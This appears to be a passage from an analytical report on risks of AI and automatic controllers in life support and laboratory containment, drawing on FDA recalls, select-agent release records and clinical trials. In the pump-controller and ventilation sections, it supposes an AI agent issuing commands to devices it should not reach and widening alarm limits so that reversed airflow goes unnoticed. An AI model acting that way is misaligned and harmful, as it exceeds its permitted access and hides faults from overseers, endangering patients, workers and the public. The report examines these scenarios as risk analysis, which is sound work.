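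The FDA's *Blood Pump Controller Correction* describes a controller that may fail to detect a connected pump without showing a visual alarm on the screen. The FDA's *Catheter Controller Recall* concerns the circuit that drives the pump. ASHE's *FDA issues early alert for heart pump controllers following 3 deaths* gives the casualty count for the purge sensor fault as of 17 August 2026.

| Fault | Count as of | Reported deaths | Reported serious injuries |
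|---|---|---|---|
| Controller fails to detect the pump | 13 June 2025 | 3 | 0 |
| Pump driver circuit fails | 12 August 2025 | 1 | 0 |
| Software error restarts the controller | 27 April 2026 | 1 | 2 |
| Part of the purge pressure sensor fails | 17 August 2026 | 3 | 37 |
| Various hardware, firmware and software faults | 8 September 2026 | 0 | 0 |

Faulty parts account for four of the eight deaths and the software error for one. The other three followed failures to detect a connected pump. Many patients who need an Impella are already close to death, so it is especially hard to know how many of the eight would have survived with a perfect controller.

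The last row comes from a September 2026 FDA alert. Abiomed had reviewed its servicing records and found heart pump controllers that needed repairs or updates. *FDA Issues Early Alert on Abiomed Heart Pump Controller Quality Issues* (newsroomamerica.com, 2026) lists failure to recognise the purge cassette, a sticking button that could leave the operator unable to control the console, an instability that could prevent start-up, and other software defects. The company asked customers to remove the affected controllers, but hospitals could keep using them while awaiting service. No one had reported a death or serious injury, so a recall can also mean that a company found a problem early.

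The FDA has also given its most serious classification to a recall of the same controller over a cybersecurity issue (FDA's *Alert*). Unlike a sticking button, a cybersecurity weakness matters for the runaway case because an AI agent outside the hospital's clinical systems would need a way to reach the controller before it could issue a command.

Johnson & Johnson has published a count of uses alongside complaints about one fault, though the fault was in the pump and not the controller. Between January 2024 and 12 April 2026, the company received 12 complaints in 107,277 cases, according to MedTech Dive, and by 7 May it had reported one associated death. Even if the company missed no deaths, one in about 107,000 cases is statistically compatible with a rate anywhere from one in 19,000 to one in four million.

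Other percentages from manufacturers are harder to interpret. Johnson & Johnson told MedTech Dive that a review of 660 complaints showed a "0.61% occurrence rate" for an earlier controller fault. That could mean 660 failures in about 108,000 uses, or four failures among the 660 complaints. Only the first would be a measure of the risk to patients.

The company put the purge sensor fault at 0.2% of cases. If that rate applied to the same 107,277 cases, there would have been about 215 failures. With 40 reported deaths and serious injuries, roughly one failure in five would have harmed somebody, and alarms, backup consoles or luck would have protected the other patients. The two figures may cover different periods, so this is only a rough estimate of how often the safeguards worked.

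### Reports about devices that use AI

Researchers have looked for AI devices in the same FDA reports, which is difficult because the database has no field showing whether a device uses AI. One group compiled a list of 508 devices from earlier catalogues, searched for reports filed between January 2015 and October 2021, and checked that each device with a report used machine learning. This left 266 events involving 25 devices.

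Of these events, 16% harmed someone and another 66% were hazards that could have. The researchers traced 82% of the events to the data going into the device and 9% to errors by the algorithm. User mistakes accounted for 7% of the events but were about four times as likely as device problems to cause harm (10 of 18, compared with 33 of 248).

These percentages mainly describe breast X-ray machines. A single mammography device accounted for 184 of the 266 events and 26 of the 43 cases of harm. In a typical case, a scan stopped halfway and the patient needed another X-ray. That counts as a problem with input data, but it is very different from a false reading in a ventilator's control loop. The 82% therefore cannot be applied to life support, although there are other reasons to think loose or faulty sensors could be dangerous there.

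Two of the reports described deaths. In one, someone had changed the settings on an ultrasound machine, and the scan missed a leaking heart valve. The researchers could not tell how much the resulting delay in treatment contributed to the death.

The other case is closer to automatic control. An anonymous reporter complained that software for calculating insulin doses lowered patients' glucose about twice as fast as was usual at other hospitals, and said that some patients had needed breathing tubes and one had died. The report gave no details of specific events and the manufacturer could not confirm them, so the FDA data do not establish that the software killed anyone. If the account is accurate, it resembles the learned-controller errors described earlier, in which every part works but the dose is wrong.

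In several other cases, the software calculated an overdose of insulin or radiation, but users noticed and prevented it from reaching the patient. A closed-loop device would deliver the dose without giving anyone a chance to check it, unless its designers built in a pause. The reports can't show how often users catch these errors, because people who correct a wrong dose have little reason to report it.

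Recalls give a broader picture but less information about harm. Reuters reports the main figures from a letter that researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale published in JAMA Health Forum in August 2025. The researchers linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls. Of those recalls, 43% came less than a year after the FDA had authorised the device, about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules.

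The number of early recalls suggests that testing before sale misses problems that users soon find. But the letter counted recalls of devices that contain AI, and some of those could have been over a cable or a label rather than the AI. Corrections can also count as recalls, and a software maker may find it easier to issue one than a company that has to replace parts.

The most disputed AI case concerns the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. In 2021 its distributor, the Johnson & Johnson company Acclarent, announced that the software would use machine learning. The device had been on the market for about three years by then, and the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. According to Reuters, between the change and November 2025 the FDA received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse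 events, and at least ten people were injured. Most of the injury reports alleged that the system had shown the surgeon the wrong location for an instrument inside the patient's head. Two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery, and both sued.

Reports per year rose about ninefold, but if surgeons also used the system nine times as often, the risk in each operation would not have changed. Surgeons may also have become more willing to report problems once they knew that the product contained AI. A count of reports therefore cannot show whether the risk changed, though a comparison of similar operations with the old and new software could.

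Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says that the reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use" when something went wrong. It also says there is no credible evidence that the AI caused the problems. Acclarent has denied the allegations in both lawsuits and says it did not design or manufacture the system. Reuters could not verify the allegations. Integra is right that the reports do not prove causation, but they do not rule it out either.

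Even if the plaintiffs are right, TruDi gave information to a surgeon, who acted on it, and did not move an instrument itself. Most devices in the reports and recalls, like most AI devices that the FDA has authorised, also inform a person, so their errors affect a patient when that person believes them. A learned controller could make an error that affects the patient before anyone has seen it. Neither the 266 events nor the TruDi reports include a case in which AI ran a ventilator or heart pump by itself.

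### Deaths in AI incident databases

Such a case might also appear in public databases of AI incidents. For *Death by AI*, Tuovinen searched two of these databases, one of which accepts submissions from the public, for words such as "fatal", "kill" and "suicide". Tuovinen then added incidents whose severity was labelled "death" in a third database, which uses AI to collect and classify news articles.

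Tuovinen sorted the incidents into five groups. The largest group, robots, had more than 50 incidents, including well over 30 crashes of autonomous vehicles. About 15 incidents involved military uses. Many of the robots contained no AI, because industrial robots usually follow conventional programs and surgeons control surgical robots by hand. In many of the car crashes, it was unclear whether the automatic driving function was on.

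The other groups were essential services, hazardous guidance, algorithmic recommendations and conversational agents. They include navigation apps that directed drivers to their deaths, and chatbots suspected of driving two people to suicide. The cases closest to medical care are a system that ranked patients for liver transplants, an algorithm that set staffing in a care home, and a suicide prevention system for veterans. These may have affected who received care, but none controlled a machine that kept a patient alive. Tuovinen does not describe a death involving AI control of life support or laboratory containment.

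That absence is limited evidence, because such a death might well not appear in these databases. Unlike a fatal car crash, the death of one ventilated patient in intensive care usually does not make the news, and doctors may attribute it to the illness. Tuovinen also calls the search tentative, and one person did all the sorting.

How much a record of no deaths shows also depends on how long learned controllers have been in use. If they had run life support for a total of 10,000 patient-days without causing a death, and any death they caused would have been identified, the true rate could still be about one death per 3,300 patient-days. At that rate, learned controllers running 20,000 ventilators continuously would cause about six deaths a day.

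## Laboratory exposure records and the estimates built on them

Laboratories in the United States must immediately tell the Federal Select Agent Program about any theft, loss or release of a dangerous microbe on its list of select agents. A release is an event that exposes a worker or lets the agent out of its primary barriers, such as a safety cabinet, though the agent may still be inside the room. Most releases don't show whether inward airflow, a further barrier around the room, would contain the agent.

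Laboratories reported 273 releases to the Federal Select Agent Program in 2024, up from 215 in 2023, according to its latest annual report (2025). The program agreed that 42 of them posed little or no risk of exposure. The other 231 exposed workers, and laboratories gave 945 people health services, from symptom checks to antibiotics. No release made anybody ill, and no infection spread among workers or outside a laboratory.

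### Why most reports come from clinical laboratories

Laboratories not registered to work with select agents sent 190 of the 273 reports, and 876 of the 945 people worked in them. Most of these laboratories test patient samples. Suppose a hospital technician opens a blood culture from a man with an unexplained fever. Two days later, the culture turns out to contain *Brucella*, a select agent that spreads easily through laboratory air. The technician had no reason to use a biosafety cabinet, so he worked on an open bench with four colleagues in the room. The hospital gives all five of them antibiotics and reports one release.

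Older reports to Congress, which CDC (2017) released after a public records request, describe the same pattern. In 2018, all 127 releases from unregistered laboratories involved work outside a cabinet or similar equipment, according to CDC's *Report to Congress on the Notifications of Thefts, Losses, or Releases* (2019). In 2020, 84 of 89 such releases did.

These exposures provide almost no evidence about automatic containment, because the sample was in the open before anyone knew what it was. The 83 reports from registered institutions are more relevant. There were 230 such institutions at the end of 2024, 181 of them approved for BSL-3 work and eight for BSL-4.

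The totals also depend on how willing laboratories are to report. US laboratories filed 83 reports of thefts, losses and releases between February 2003 and the end of 2006, or about 21 a year, and 243 in 2009 alone. Confirmed illnesses did not rise, with seven workers falling ill in the first period and one in 2009. A jump in reports, such as the one from 2023 to 2024, is therefore weak evidence that laboratories have become more dangerous.

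### How many releases come from equipment

The annual report for 2024 mentions equipment failure as a possible cause of a release but does not give the number of cases. Reports to Congress give it for several earlier years. The 2020 figures come from the *Report to Congress* (2021) by the US departments of agriculture and health (USDA and HHS). The 2019 figures come from *Records Reveal Safety Lapses and Violations at U.S. Biosafety Laboratories*, a press release by Judicial Watch, a conservative foundation that obtained the records.

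| Year | Releases | Due to equipment or mechanical failure | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 196 | 9 | 5% |
| 2010 | 250 | 6 | 2% |
| 2011 | 235 | 13 | 6% |
| 2012 | 238 | 3 | 1% |
| 2013 | 197 | 10 | 5% |
| 2014 | 168 | 3 | 2% |
| 2018 | 193 | 9 | 5% |
| 2019 | 219 | 16 | 7% |
| 2020 | 158 | 19 | 12% |

Over these nine years, equipment failure accounts for 88 of 1,854 releases, or just under 5%. The counts before 2014 include possible releases, such as spills that stayed within the laboratory's barriers, so the years are not perfectly comparable.

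The share is low partly because the total includes releases from open benches in hospitals. The reports for 2011, 2018 and 2020 have enough detail to separate registered laboratories from the others, and every equipment failure in those years occurred in a registered one. Equipment failure accounted for 12% of releases in registered laboratories in 2011, 14% in 2018 and 28% in 2020, or 41 of 246 (one in six) over the three years. Equipment failure is therefore a regular cause of releases in high-containment research, although handling errors, needlesticks and torn gloves together cause many more.

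None of the reports records how many of these failures involved ventilation. A cracked centrifuge tube holder and a stopped exhaust fan could both count as equipment failure. Ventilation's share of releases from registered laboratories could therefore be anywhere from almost zero to about one in six.

The definition of a release also excludes ventilation failures in which no worker is exposed and nothing leaves its primary barrier, however long the airflow is reversed. When the Boston laboratories lost their exhaust fans in 2016, for example, the microbes were locked in freezers, so the failure was not a release. A count of such failures would be the best evidence on how often ventilation control goes wrong, but these reports don't provide one.

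### Infections and deaths

Infections are much rarer than exposures. The reports to Congress for 2003 to 2014 describe 18 infected workers, including three who had no symptoms when blood tests detected their infections. None of the descriptions mentions a ventilation failure, though several give no cause. In one incident, staff misidentified a strain of *Francisella tularensis*, which causes tularaemia, and three of them fell ill after handling it at a lower biosafety level than it required.

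According to the Federal Select Agent Program, no laboratory worker has died from work with select agents in regulated laboratories since the program began in 2003, and no member of the public has fallen ill from it. However, in 2008 a cow in a supposedly uninfected herd next to a research herd tested positive for brucellosis. The government fined the institution $425,000 and suspended its research.

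The count of 18 infections and no deaths covers only agents on the list. Tuberculosis, which the BSL-3 laboratories in Boston mainly study, is not on it. The virus that causes COVID-19 is covered only in certain artificial combinations with the original SARS virus. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024) notes that no other federal law on laboratory biosafety carries enforceable penalties, and that federal policies generally do not cover privately funded research. If a company's worker caught an unlisted virus in its laboratory, the infection might not appear in any federal count.

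Canada collects reports on a wider range of microbes through a mandatory national system for incidents with human pathogens and toxins, described in *Multivariate analyses of risk factors associated with laboratory exposure incidents* (El Jaouhari, Atchessi and colleagues, 2022). In *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021*, El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues (2022) found nine exposure incidents that led to an infection or poisoning. Six involved *Salmonella* or *E. coli*, neither of which is a US select agent. Most of the people affected were highly educated and had years of experience with microbes, so inexperience does not explain most of the cases.

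Two worldwide reviews also count infections instead of exposures. Dhawan, who co-authored both, cites them in *Modeling risk of inadvertent laboratory origin outbreaks* (2025). The first found 309 infections and eight deaths between 2000 and 2021. The second extended the period to 2024 and found 712 infections. Research laboratories accounted for 276 infections and eight deaths, and clinical laboratories for 227 infections and five deaths. The other 209 infections were outside those two groups.

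Three extra years are unlikely to explain why the total more than doubled. Much of the difference probably comes from where the reviewers looked and what they counted, which suggests that neither total is close to complete. Among the 503 infections in research and clinical laboratories, about one in 39 was fatal. The true fatality rate is probably lower, because medical journals are more likely to report deaths than nonfatal illnesses.

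Needlesticks and poor use of protective equipment or containment measures were major risk factors in both research and clinical laboratories. Research laboratories also often reported inadequate decontamination, and clinical laboratories reported mishandled samples. But the cause of most infections is unknown or unreported. A needlestick is hard to miss, but people often don't notice inhaling a few bacteria, so a ranking of known causes probably understates airborne infection, which ventilation is meant to prevent.

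### The chance that one laboratory starts a pandemic

*Brucella*, anthrax and tularaemia rarely or never pass from one person to another, so a worker who catches one of them is usually the only victim. A new strain of influenza, however, could spread from an infected worker to many other people. *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), by the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the health-security specialist Thomas Inglesby, estimates the danger from laboratories that alter dangerous influenza viruses so that they spread more easily between mammals. This research is a very small part of BSL-3 work.

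Their estimate multiplies two probabilities:

chance of a pandemic = chance that a worker becomes infected × chance that the infection then spreads widely.

The estimate uses about a 0.2% chance of a laboratory-acquired infection for each year that one laboratory operates, based on US select-agent records. It also uses a 5 to 60% chance that such an infection starts a pandemic, based on models of how outbreaks begin. Multiplying the two gives roughly 0.01 to 0.1% per laboratory-year, or one pandemic in every 1,000 to 10,000 laboratory-years. Ten laboratories doing this work for ten years would have a 1 to 10% chance of starting one.

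Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated an expected toll of between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. This is an average over all possible outcomes. In almost every year nobody would die, but the average is high because in a very rare year a severe influenza pandemic could kill many millions of people.

Ron Fouchier, a virologist in Rotterdam whose team had done experiments of this kind, replied in 2015. He argued that the historical infection rate did not apply to his laboratory, which took extra precautions such as vaccinating its staff and having them wear respirators. He estimated that it would cause less than one pandemic in 33 billion years, a rate more than three million times lower than the low end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range.

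The main disagreement is over how often a worker becomes infected. If an infection had a 5% chance of spreading widely, Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure, Fouchier's estimate of one pandemic in 33 billion years would require his laboratory to have only one infection in about 1.7 billion years. If isolation and antiviral drugs made wide spread a thousand times less likely, it would still require only one infection in 1.7 million years. Lipsitch and Inglesby's figure is one infection in 500 years.

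No record could confirm a rate as low as Fouchier's. Registered US institutions reported no illness from a release in 2018, 2019, 2020 or 2024. More than 220 institutions were registered each year, which gives about 900 institution-years. Even with this favourable selection of years, the rule of three shows only that the rate is probably below one illness in 300 institution-years, so it could still be one in 500. The limit per laboratory would be lower, because an institution may have several laboratories. To support a rate below one in a million laboratory-years, the 1,362 BSL-3 laboratories registered in 2008 would have to run for about 2,200 years without an infection.

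Fouchier is right that an average across many laboratories, based on a handful of infections and largely on bacteria, may overstate the risk in one careful influenza laboratory. Vaccination alone could plausibly lower that risk a lot. But a rate of one in a million or lower requires several precautions to fail almost independently of one another, and a single mistake can remove all of them.

In the tularaemia incident, for example, the workers handled a dangerous strain as if it were a milder one, so they never used the protection it required. To illustrate with hypothetical figures, if a laboratory mislabelled a vial of altered influenza once in 100,000 years, and this infected somebody one time in ten, mislabelling alone would cause one infection in a million years, however good the laboratory's respirators were.

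The plausible range for a specialised influenza laboratory is therefore wide, but its lower end can't be anywhere near one pandemic in 33 billion years. More recent modelling has not removed the uncertainty. Dhawan, who tried to model outbreaks that begin in laboratories, mentions low precision and wide confidence intervals.

### What AI control of ventilation could add

AI could change how many ventilation faults occur or what kind occur, and these two changes would affect risk very differently. The figures in the two examples below are illustrative.

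Suppose first that equipment causes 5% of all releases and that one equipment failure in five involves ventilation. Ventilation faults then cause 1% of releases. If a learned controller doubled the number of these faults and changed nothing else, total releases would rise by 1%. In general, the increase is

share of releases due to ventilation × (m − 1),

where m is the number of ventilation faults under AI control divided by the number before.

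| Share of releases due to ventilation | AI doubles the faults | AI multiplies them by 10 | AI multiplies them by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +1% | +9% | +99% |
| 5% | +5% | +45% | +495% |
| 17% | +17% | +153% | +1,683% |

The last row is an upper limit because it assumes that every equipment failure in a registered laboratory is a ventilation fault. In the first row, even a controller ten times worse than the old one would add less to the total than the year-to-year change in reports. A worse controller would also be hard to detect. A 1% share of the 83 releases from registered laboratories in 2024 would be about one ventilation release a year, and an increase to two could easily be chance.

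The same formula limits the benefits, because even a perfect controller, with an m of zero, could prevent only the releases that ventilation faults cause now. If those are 1% of all releases, better training with needles would probably prevent more exposures than any improvement in ventilation.

This calculation treats every release as equally serious. A needlestick exposes one worker, who usually knows about it and can get treatment within the hour. Air from a spill may reach ten people in a corridor who are unprotected and don't know they have been exposed. If ventilation faults cause one release in 100 but expose ten people each time, while every other release exposes one person, the faults account for about 9% of exposures.

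A more basic problem is that the 1% comes from past faults, most of which probably affected one room and lasted until somebody noticed. An AI system that controls many laboratories could cause a fault that lasts longer or affects all of them at once.

Suppose each laboratory has one serious spill a year, at a random time, and microbes leave the room only if the spill happens while the airflow is reversed. If staff restore the airflow within four hours, the chance that the spill happens during the reversal is about 1 in 2,200. If an agent has widened the alarm limits, as in the earlier example of the electricity bill, and nobody notices the reversed airflow for 30 days, the chance rises to about 8%. The table extends the calculation to 200 laboratories that all use the same system.

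| Fault | Average number of escapes |
|---|---|
| One laboratory, 4 hours | 0.0005 |
| One laboratory, 30 days | 0.08 |
| 200 laboratories at once, 4 hours | 0.09 |
| 200 laboratories at once, 30 days | 16 |

A fault shared by many laboratories does not by itself raise the long-run average number of escapes, but it makes any escapes happen at about the same time. If each of the 200 laboratories has its own four-hour failure once a century, there are two failures a year in total and about one escape in 1,100 years. One four-hour failure per century that affects all 200 at once gives the same average. The timing matters because health officials who can trace the contacts of one infected worker may be unable to do so in 16 cities in the same month.

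In this example, the length of the fault does raise the average, by a factor of 180. A fault that is both long and shared could cause more escapes in one month than the 200 laboratories would otherwise have in many thousands of years. Records of past releases do not reflect this risk, because none of those laboratories is known to have had a controller that could hide its own faults.

Most of the 16 escapes would infect nobody, and most laboratories work with microbes that hardly spread between people, so there would be fewer than 16 outbreaks. In the worst case, all 16 laboratories would hold a pandemic-capable virus and each escape would infect one person. Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate of the chance that one such infection spreads widely is 5%, which would give a 56% chance that at least one of the 16 did. Very few laboratories hold such a virus, so the real figure would be far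 lower.

But one spill a year may be too low if the fault also weakens safety cabinets that share the building's exhaust ducts, because ordinary work inside them could then release microbes into the air. Over 30 days, each laboratory might have 20 working days on which that could happen, instead of a one-in-twelve chance of a spill.

A single fault that affects 200 sites is much harder to produce than one that affects the rooms of one building. Rooms in a building often share ducts, a network and a control program, whereas separate institutions have different fans, layouts and suppliers. The same wrong command might reverse the airflow in one laboratory and only trip an alarm in another. A shared fault would be more likely if the institutions had a common supplier with remote access, or if one AI agent managed energy for many of them.

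Hardwired interlocks between the supply and exhaust fans would change both examples. If the interlocks failed independently in one laboratory in 100, a command that slowed the exhaust at 200 sites would reverse the airflow at only about two of them, and the average number of escapes over 30 days would fall from 16 to 0.16.

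## Clinical trials of automatic and learned control

Accident reports and exposure records show that harm occurred, but rarely whether manual control would have been safer. Randomised trials can test this by assigning patients at random to either an automatic controller or staff who adjust the treatment by hand, then comparing the two groups. The trials below cover ventilation, insulin, anaesthesia, sedation and blood pressure, and nearly all tested controllers with hand-written rules.

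### Ventilators that adjust themselves

The ACTiVE trial tested INTELLiVENT-ASV, the Hamilton Medical mode that regulates both oxygen and carbon dioxide. The Bottom Line's *ACTiVE*, a summary and critique of the trial, describes how the mode chooses its settings:

1. The clinician selects a type of patient, which sets the targets. The usual ones are an oxygen saturation of 92 to 96% and an exhaled carbon dioxide pressure of 35 to 45 millimetres of mercury. Patients with brain injuries have a higher oxygen target.
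2. The ventilator compares exhaled carbon dioxide with the target. If it is too high, the ventilator increases the minute volume, which is the total amount of gas the patient breathes in a minute.
3. A formula divides the minute volume into a breath size and a breathing rate.
4. The ventilator compares oxygen saturation with its target. It then adjusts the share of oxygen in the gas and the pressure that keeps the lungs partly open between breaths.
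5. Once the patient takes at least five breaths in a row unaided, the ventilator adapts its support. It returns to the previous level if breathing, oxygen or circulation gets worse.

The third step involves a trade-off between breath size and breathing rate. Ten litres a minute could be 20 breaths of 500 millilitres or 40 of 250. About 150 millilitres of each breath fill the airways and never reach the parts of the lung that exchange gas, so the slower pattern delivers 7 useful litres a minute and the faster one only 4. But larger breaths stretch the lungs more. The formula is meant to find the combination that takes the least work and puts the least energy into the lungs.

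*Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (2026) reports a trial in seven intensive care units in the Netherlands and Switzerland. Researchers assigned 1,514 adults to automated ventilation with INTELLiVENT-ASV or to conventional ventilation under a detailed protocol. They analysed 1,201 and excluded the other 313, mainly because they sought written consent only after treatment had begun and did not obtain it.

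The main measure was how many of the first 28 days a patient spent alive and off the ventilator. The median was 16.7 days with automatic control and 16.3 with conventional ventilation, a difference that chance could easily explain. Within 28 days, 37.2% of patients in the automatic group and 36.5% in the conventional group died.

Severe lack of oxygen affected 16.0% of patients in the automatic group and 21.1% in the other group. Rescue treatments, such as turning a patient face down, were also less common in the automatic group, at 14.4% versus 20.3%. Neither difference was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they compared.

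The Bottom Line concludes that the trial establishes the safety of automatic modes. That is reasonable for common harms in patients like those in the trial, but the trial excluded people whose pulse oximeter was likely to give the controller false readings, for instance because of carbon monoxide poisoning. It also excluded people with severe obesity, restrictive lung disease or certain nerve and muscle diseases. A controller might well make more mistakes with such patients, and the trial could not test this.

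An earlier review was more favourable. Rose, Schultz and colleagues (2025), in *Automated versus non-automated weaning for reducing the duration of mechanical ventilation*, combined 62 randomised trials with 5,052 patients, almost all adults. Automatic systems shortened ventilation by 24%, or 1.7 days in adults according to NEJM Clinician. They also reduced the number of patients who needed their breathing tube put back in. The relative risk of death was 6% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 18% lower to 7% higher, so the trials did not establish that automation saves lives.

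That review's search ended in February 2024, before ACTiVE finished. The quality of manual care may explain part of the difference in results. Some of the earlier trials compared automation with ordinary care, whereas ACTiVE required staff to check at least three times a day whether each patient was ready for less support. If the main advantage of an automatic ventilator is that it never misses a check, it will help least where staff already check often.

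Another meta-analysis, *Technology-Enhanced Strategies to Optimize Positive End-Expiratory Pressure* (2026), found no reduction in time on ventilation and a possible reduction in deaths, but the certainty of its evidence was low or very low.

### Automated insulin

Insulin trials follow patients for months at home, so they test a controller with less supervision than an intensive care unit provides. *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems and Glucose Management in Children and Adolescents* (Steiman de Visser, Waraich and colleagues, 2025) combined 11 randomised trials with 901 participants who had type 1 diabetes. Automated delivery increased the time glucose spent in the target range by 11.5 percentage points, or almost three hours a day. The improvement was largest at night, at about 20 points.

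*Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Ali, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) also found a benefit in adults, with a gain of 22 points across ten trials with 786 participants.

The two most dangerous events are severe hypoglycaemia, in which glucose falls so low that a person may lose consciousness, and ketoacidosis, a build-up of acid caused by too little insulin. In the trials that Steiman de Visser and colleagues reviewed, eight participants developed ketoacidosis, seven of them in the automated groups. The reviewers state in their summary that automation did not increase adverse events, but in their own analysis the rate of ketoacidosis was 2.24 times that of the control groups (confidence interval 1.13 to 4.42).

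That interval looks too narrow for eight events. About 58% of all participants used automated delivery. If the same share applied to the trials that reported ketoacidosis, and the device made no difference, at least seven of the eight events would still fall in the automated group about 9% of the time. The result is a reason for larger studies to check whether automation raises the risk, but it is too weak to show that automation doubles it.

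Harm is more likely to come from equipment failure or incorrect use than from a bad algorithm. *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* reports that investigators consistently attributed ketoacidosis to failed infusion sets, the tubing that carries insulin into the body, or to people not using the device as intended. Suppose the tube comes loose while a teenager is asleep. Her glucose rises and the controller, working correctly, orders more insulin, which leaks into the sheets. Someone who injects long-acting insulin once a day would still have a supply in the body.

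Severe hypoglycaemia is just as hard to assess. The estimated risk ratio in four of the trials with young people was 1.70 (interval 0.63 to 4.60). For children under seven, *Efficacy and safety of hybrid closed-loop systems in children* gives an odds ratio of 1.51 (interval 0.22 to 10.51). These intervals are so wide that automation could greatly reduce or greatly increase the risk.

Rates can also look more precise than they are when they rest on very few events. *Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes*, a six-month randomised trial of 252 children and adults, reports 1.82 episodes of severe hypoglycaemia per 100 patient-years with automated delivery. That is about one episode among the 129 people in that group.

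### Anaesthesia and blood pressure

Harm can develop faster during surgery, but a professional is in the room. An automatic anaesthesia system usually reads the bispectral index, a score from 0 to 100 calculated from the brain's electrical activity, and adjusts the drug to hold it near a target. *Summary of "Closed-loop systems for automated hypnotic drug delivery during general anaesthesia"* (Eichhorn, 2026) describes a meta-analysis of 17 trials with 1,898 patients. The share of time the score stayed near its target was 17.6 percentage points higher with automatic systems. Patients also spent less time under excessively deep anaesthesia, but time under anaesthesia that was too light did not differ.

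Many such systems set the dose based on how far the score is from the target, how large that error has been over time, and which way it is moving. *Pharmacokinetic-pharmacodynamic relationship of anesthetic drugs* warns that this kind of controller can oscillate and may become erratic if interference hides the measurement. It suggests that a controller with a mathematical model of how the drug spreads and acts is probably safer. Such a model gives the controller an estimate of how much drug is already in the body.

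Alvarado-Sánchez, Abril-Calderón and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-loop vasopressor systems for hemodynamic control in perioperative and critical care settings*, found six randomised trials of automatic blood pressure control, with a total of 215 patients. Automatic control increased the share of time that pressure was within the target range by 34 percentage points and reduced the share spent below it by 18 points. These effects are large, but most of the trials covered only the operation or the two to four hours after it.

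Only three of the six trials reported major complications. The pooled risk was 27% lower with automatic control, with a confidence interval from 85% lower to more than three times as high. The meta-analysis's prediction interval, the range in which the true risk ratio in a similar future trial would probably lie, runs from almost zero to 1,607. Because that range includes both much lower and much higher risk, a finding of "no significant difference in complications" is not reassuring.

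Small trials can still reveal frequent problems. In one early blood-pressure study that Felippe and colleagues describe, staff had to interrupt automatic control in 7 of 60 patients (12%) because the monitor failed, mostly when patients shivered.

*Performance of closed-loop systems for intravenous drug administration* (Spataru, Eiben and Pluddemann, 2024) reviewed 32 studies of automatic drug delivery during surgery and intensive care. Most of the studies had a moderate or high risk of bias, and the certainty of the evidence was low or very low for most outcomes.

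### Sedasys

Sedasys, an automatic drug system made by a Johnson & Johnson company, was sold in the United States but later left the market. It gave the sedative propofol during colonoscopies and examinations of the upper gut. It measured oxygen saturation, breathing, heart rate and blood pressure, and periodically prompted the patient through an earpiece to squeeze a vibrating handset. If the patient did not respond or oxygen fell, Sedasys reduced or stopped the drug. Only a clinician could raise the dose to deepen sedation.

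That one-way design protected patients from the most dangerous error, which is giving so much propofol that the patient stops breathing. A patient given too little is uncomfortable but can say so.

Pambianco, Vargo and colleagues (2011), in *Computer-assisted personalized sedation for upper endoscopy and colonoscopy*, randomly assigned 1,000 adults to Sedasys or to the usual sedation by the endoscopy team. Patients on Sedasys had shorter and shallower falls in blood oxygen, and 5.8% had an adverse event, compared with 8.7% in the other group. The two groups received different drugs, so the trial did not isolate the effect of the controller.

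The FDA rejected Sedasys in 2010 and approved it in 2013, for healthy adults only and with an anaesthesia professional immediately available. Requiring that professional reduced the savings that were its main selling point. Anaesthesiologists had opposed the machine, and many doctors preferred the deeper sedation that anaesthesia staff could provide. Johnson & Johnson stopped selling Sedasys in 2016 because of poor sales, so its withdrawal is not evidence that it was dangerous. But too few hospitals used it for its record to reveal a rare fatal fault.

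### Controllers that learn from old records

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to make a series of choices from rewards. A program learning chess this way can lose millions of games, but learning by trial and error in intensive care could kill patients. Researchers there have therefore mostly trained programs on records of what doctors did and what happened next.

The best-known example is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) described in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat the resulting low blood pressure with fluids and vasopressors, but often disagree about how much of each to give.

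The researchers divided each patient's treatment into four-hour blocks. They sorted the patient's condition in each block into one of 750 states and the treatment into one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor dose. Survival earned 100 points and death cost 100. The program then estimated how good each choice was in each state:

value of a choice = average of (points received + value of the best choice in the next state).

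If 80% of patients survive after a final choice, its value is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60. A choice followed by 70% survival has a value of 40. The program works backwards from the final blocks to the earlier ones and recommends the choice with the highest value in each state.

On average, the AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given. Deaths were least common among patients whose actual doses were close to its recommendations. In 2021, Peine, Hallawa and colleagues applied a similar method to ventilators in *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm to dynamically optimize mechanical ventilation in critical care*. Their program, VentAI, chose the breath size, the oxygen concentration and the pressure between breaths. Its estimated score was also higher than the doctors'. Both studies tested their programs only on past patient records.

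### Why past records can mislead

Doctors may choose a treatment for good reasons that they don't record. Suppose 1,000 patients have identical records, but 100 of them have mottled skin, a sign of poor circulation that the doctor sees but nobody writes down. Suppose also that half of those 100 will die, compared with 10% of the others, whatever dose of vasopressor they get. Doctors give a high dose to 80 of the mottled patients and to 90 of the other 900.

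| Dose | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 170 | 49 | 29% |
| Low | 830 | 91 | 11% |

A program trained on these records would wrongly estimate that a high dose almost triples the risk of death. It might then withhold the drug from a patient who needs it. More records of the same kind would reduce the program's uncertainty about this estimate without correcting it.

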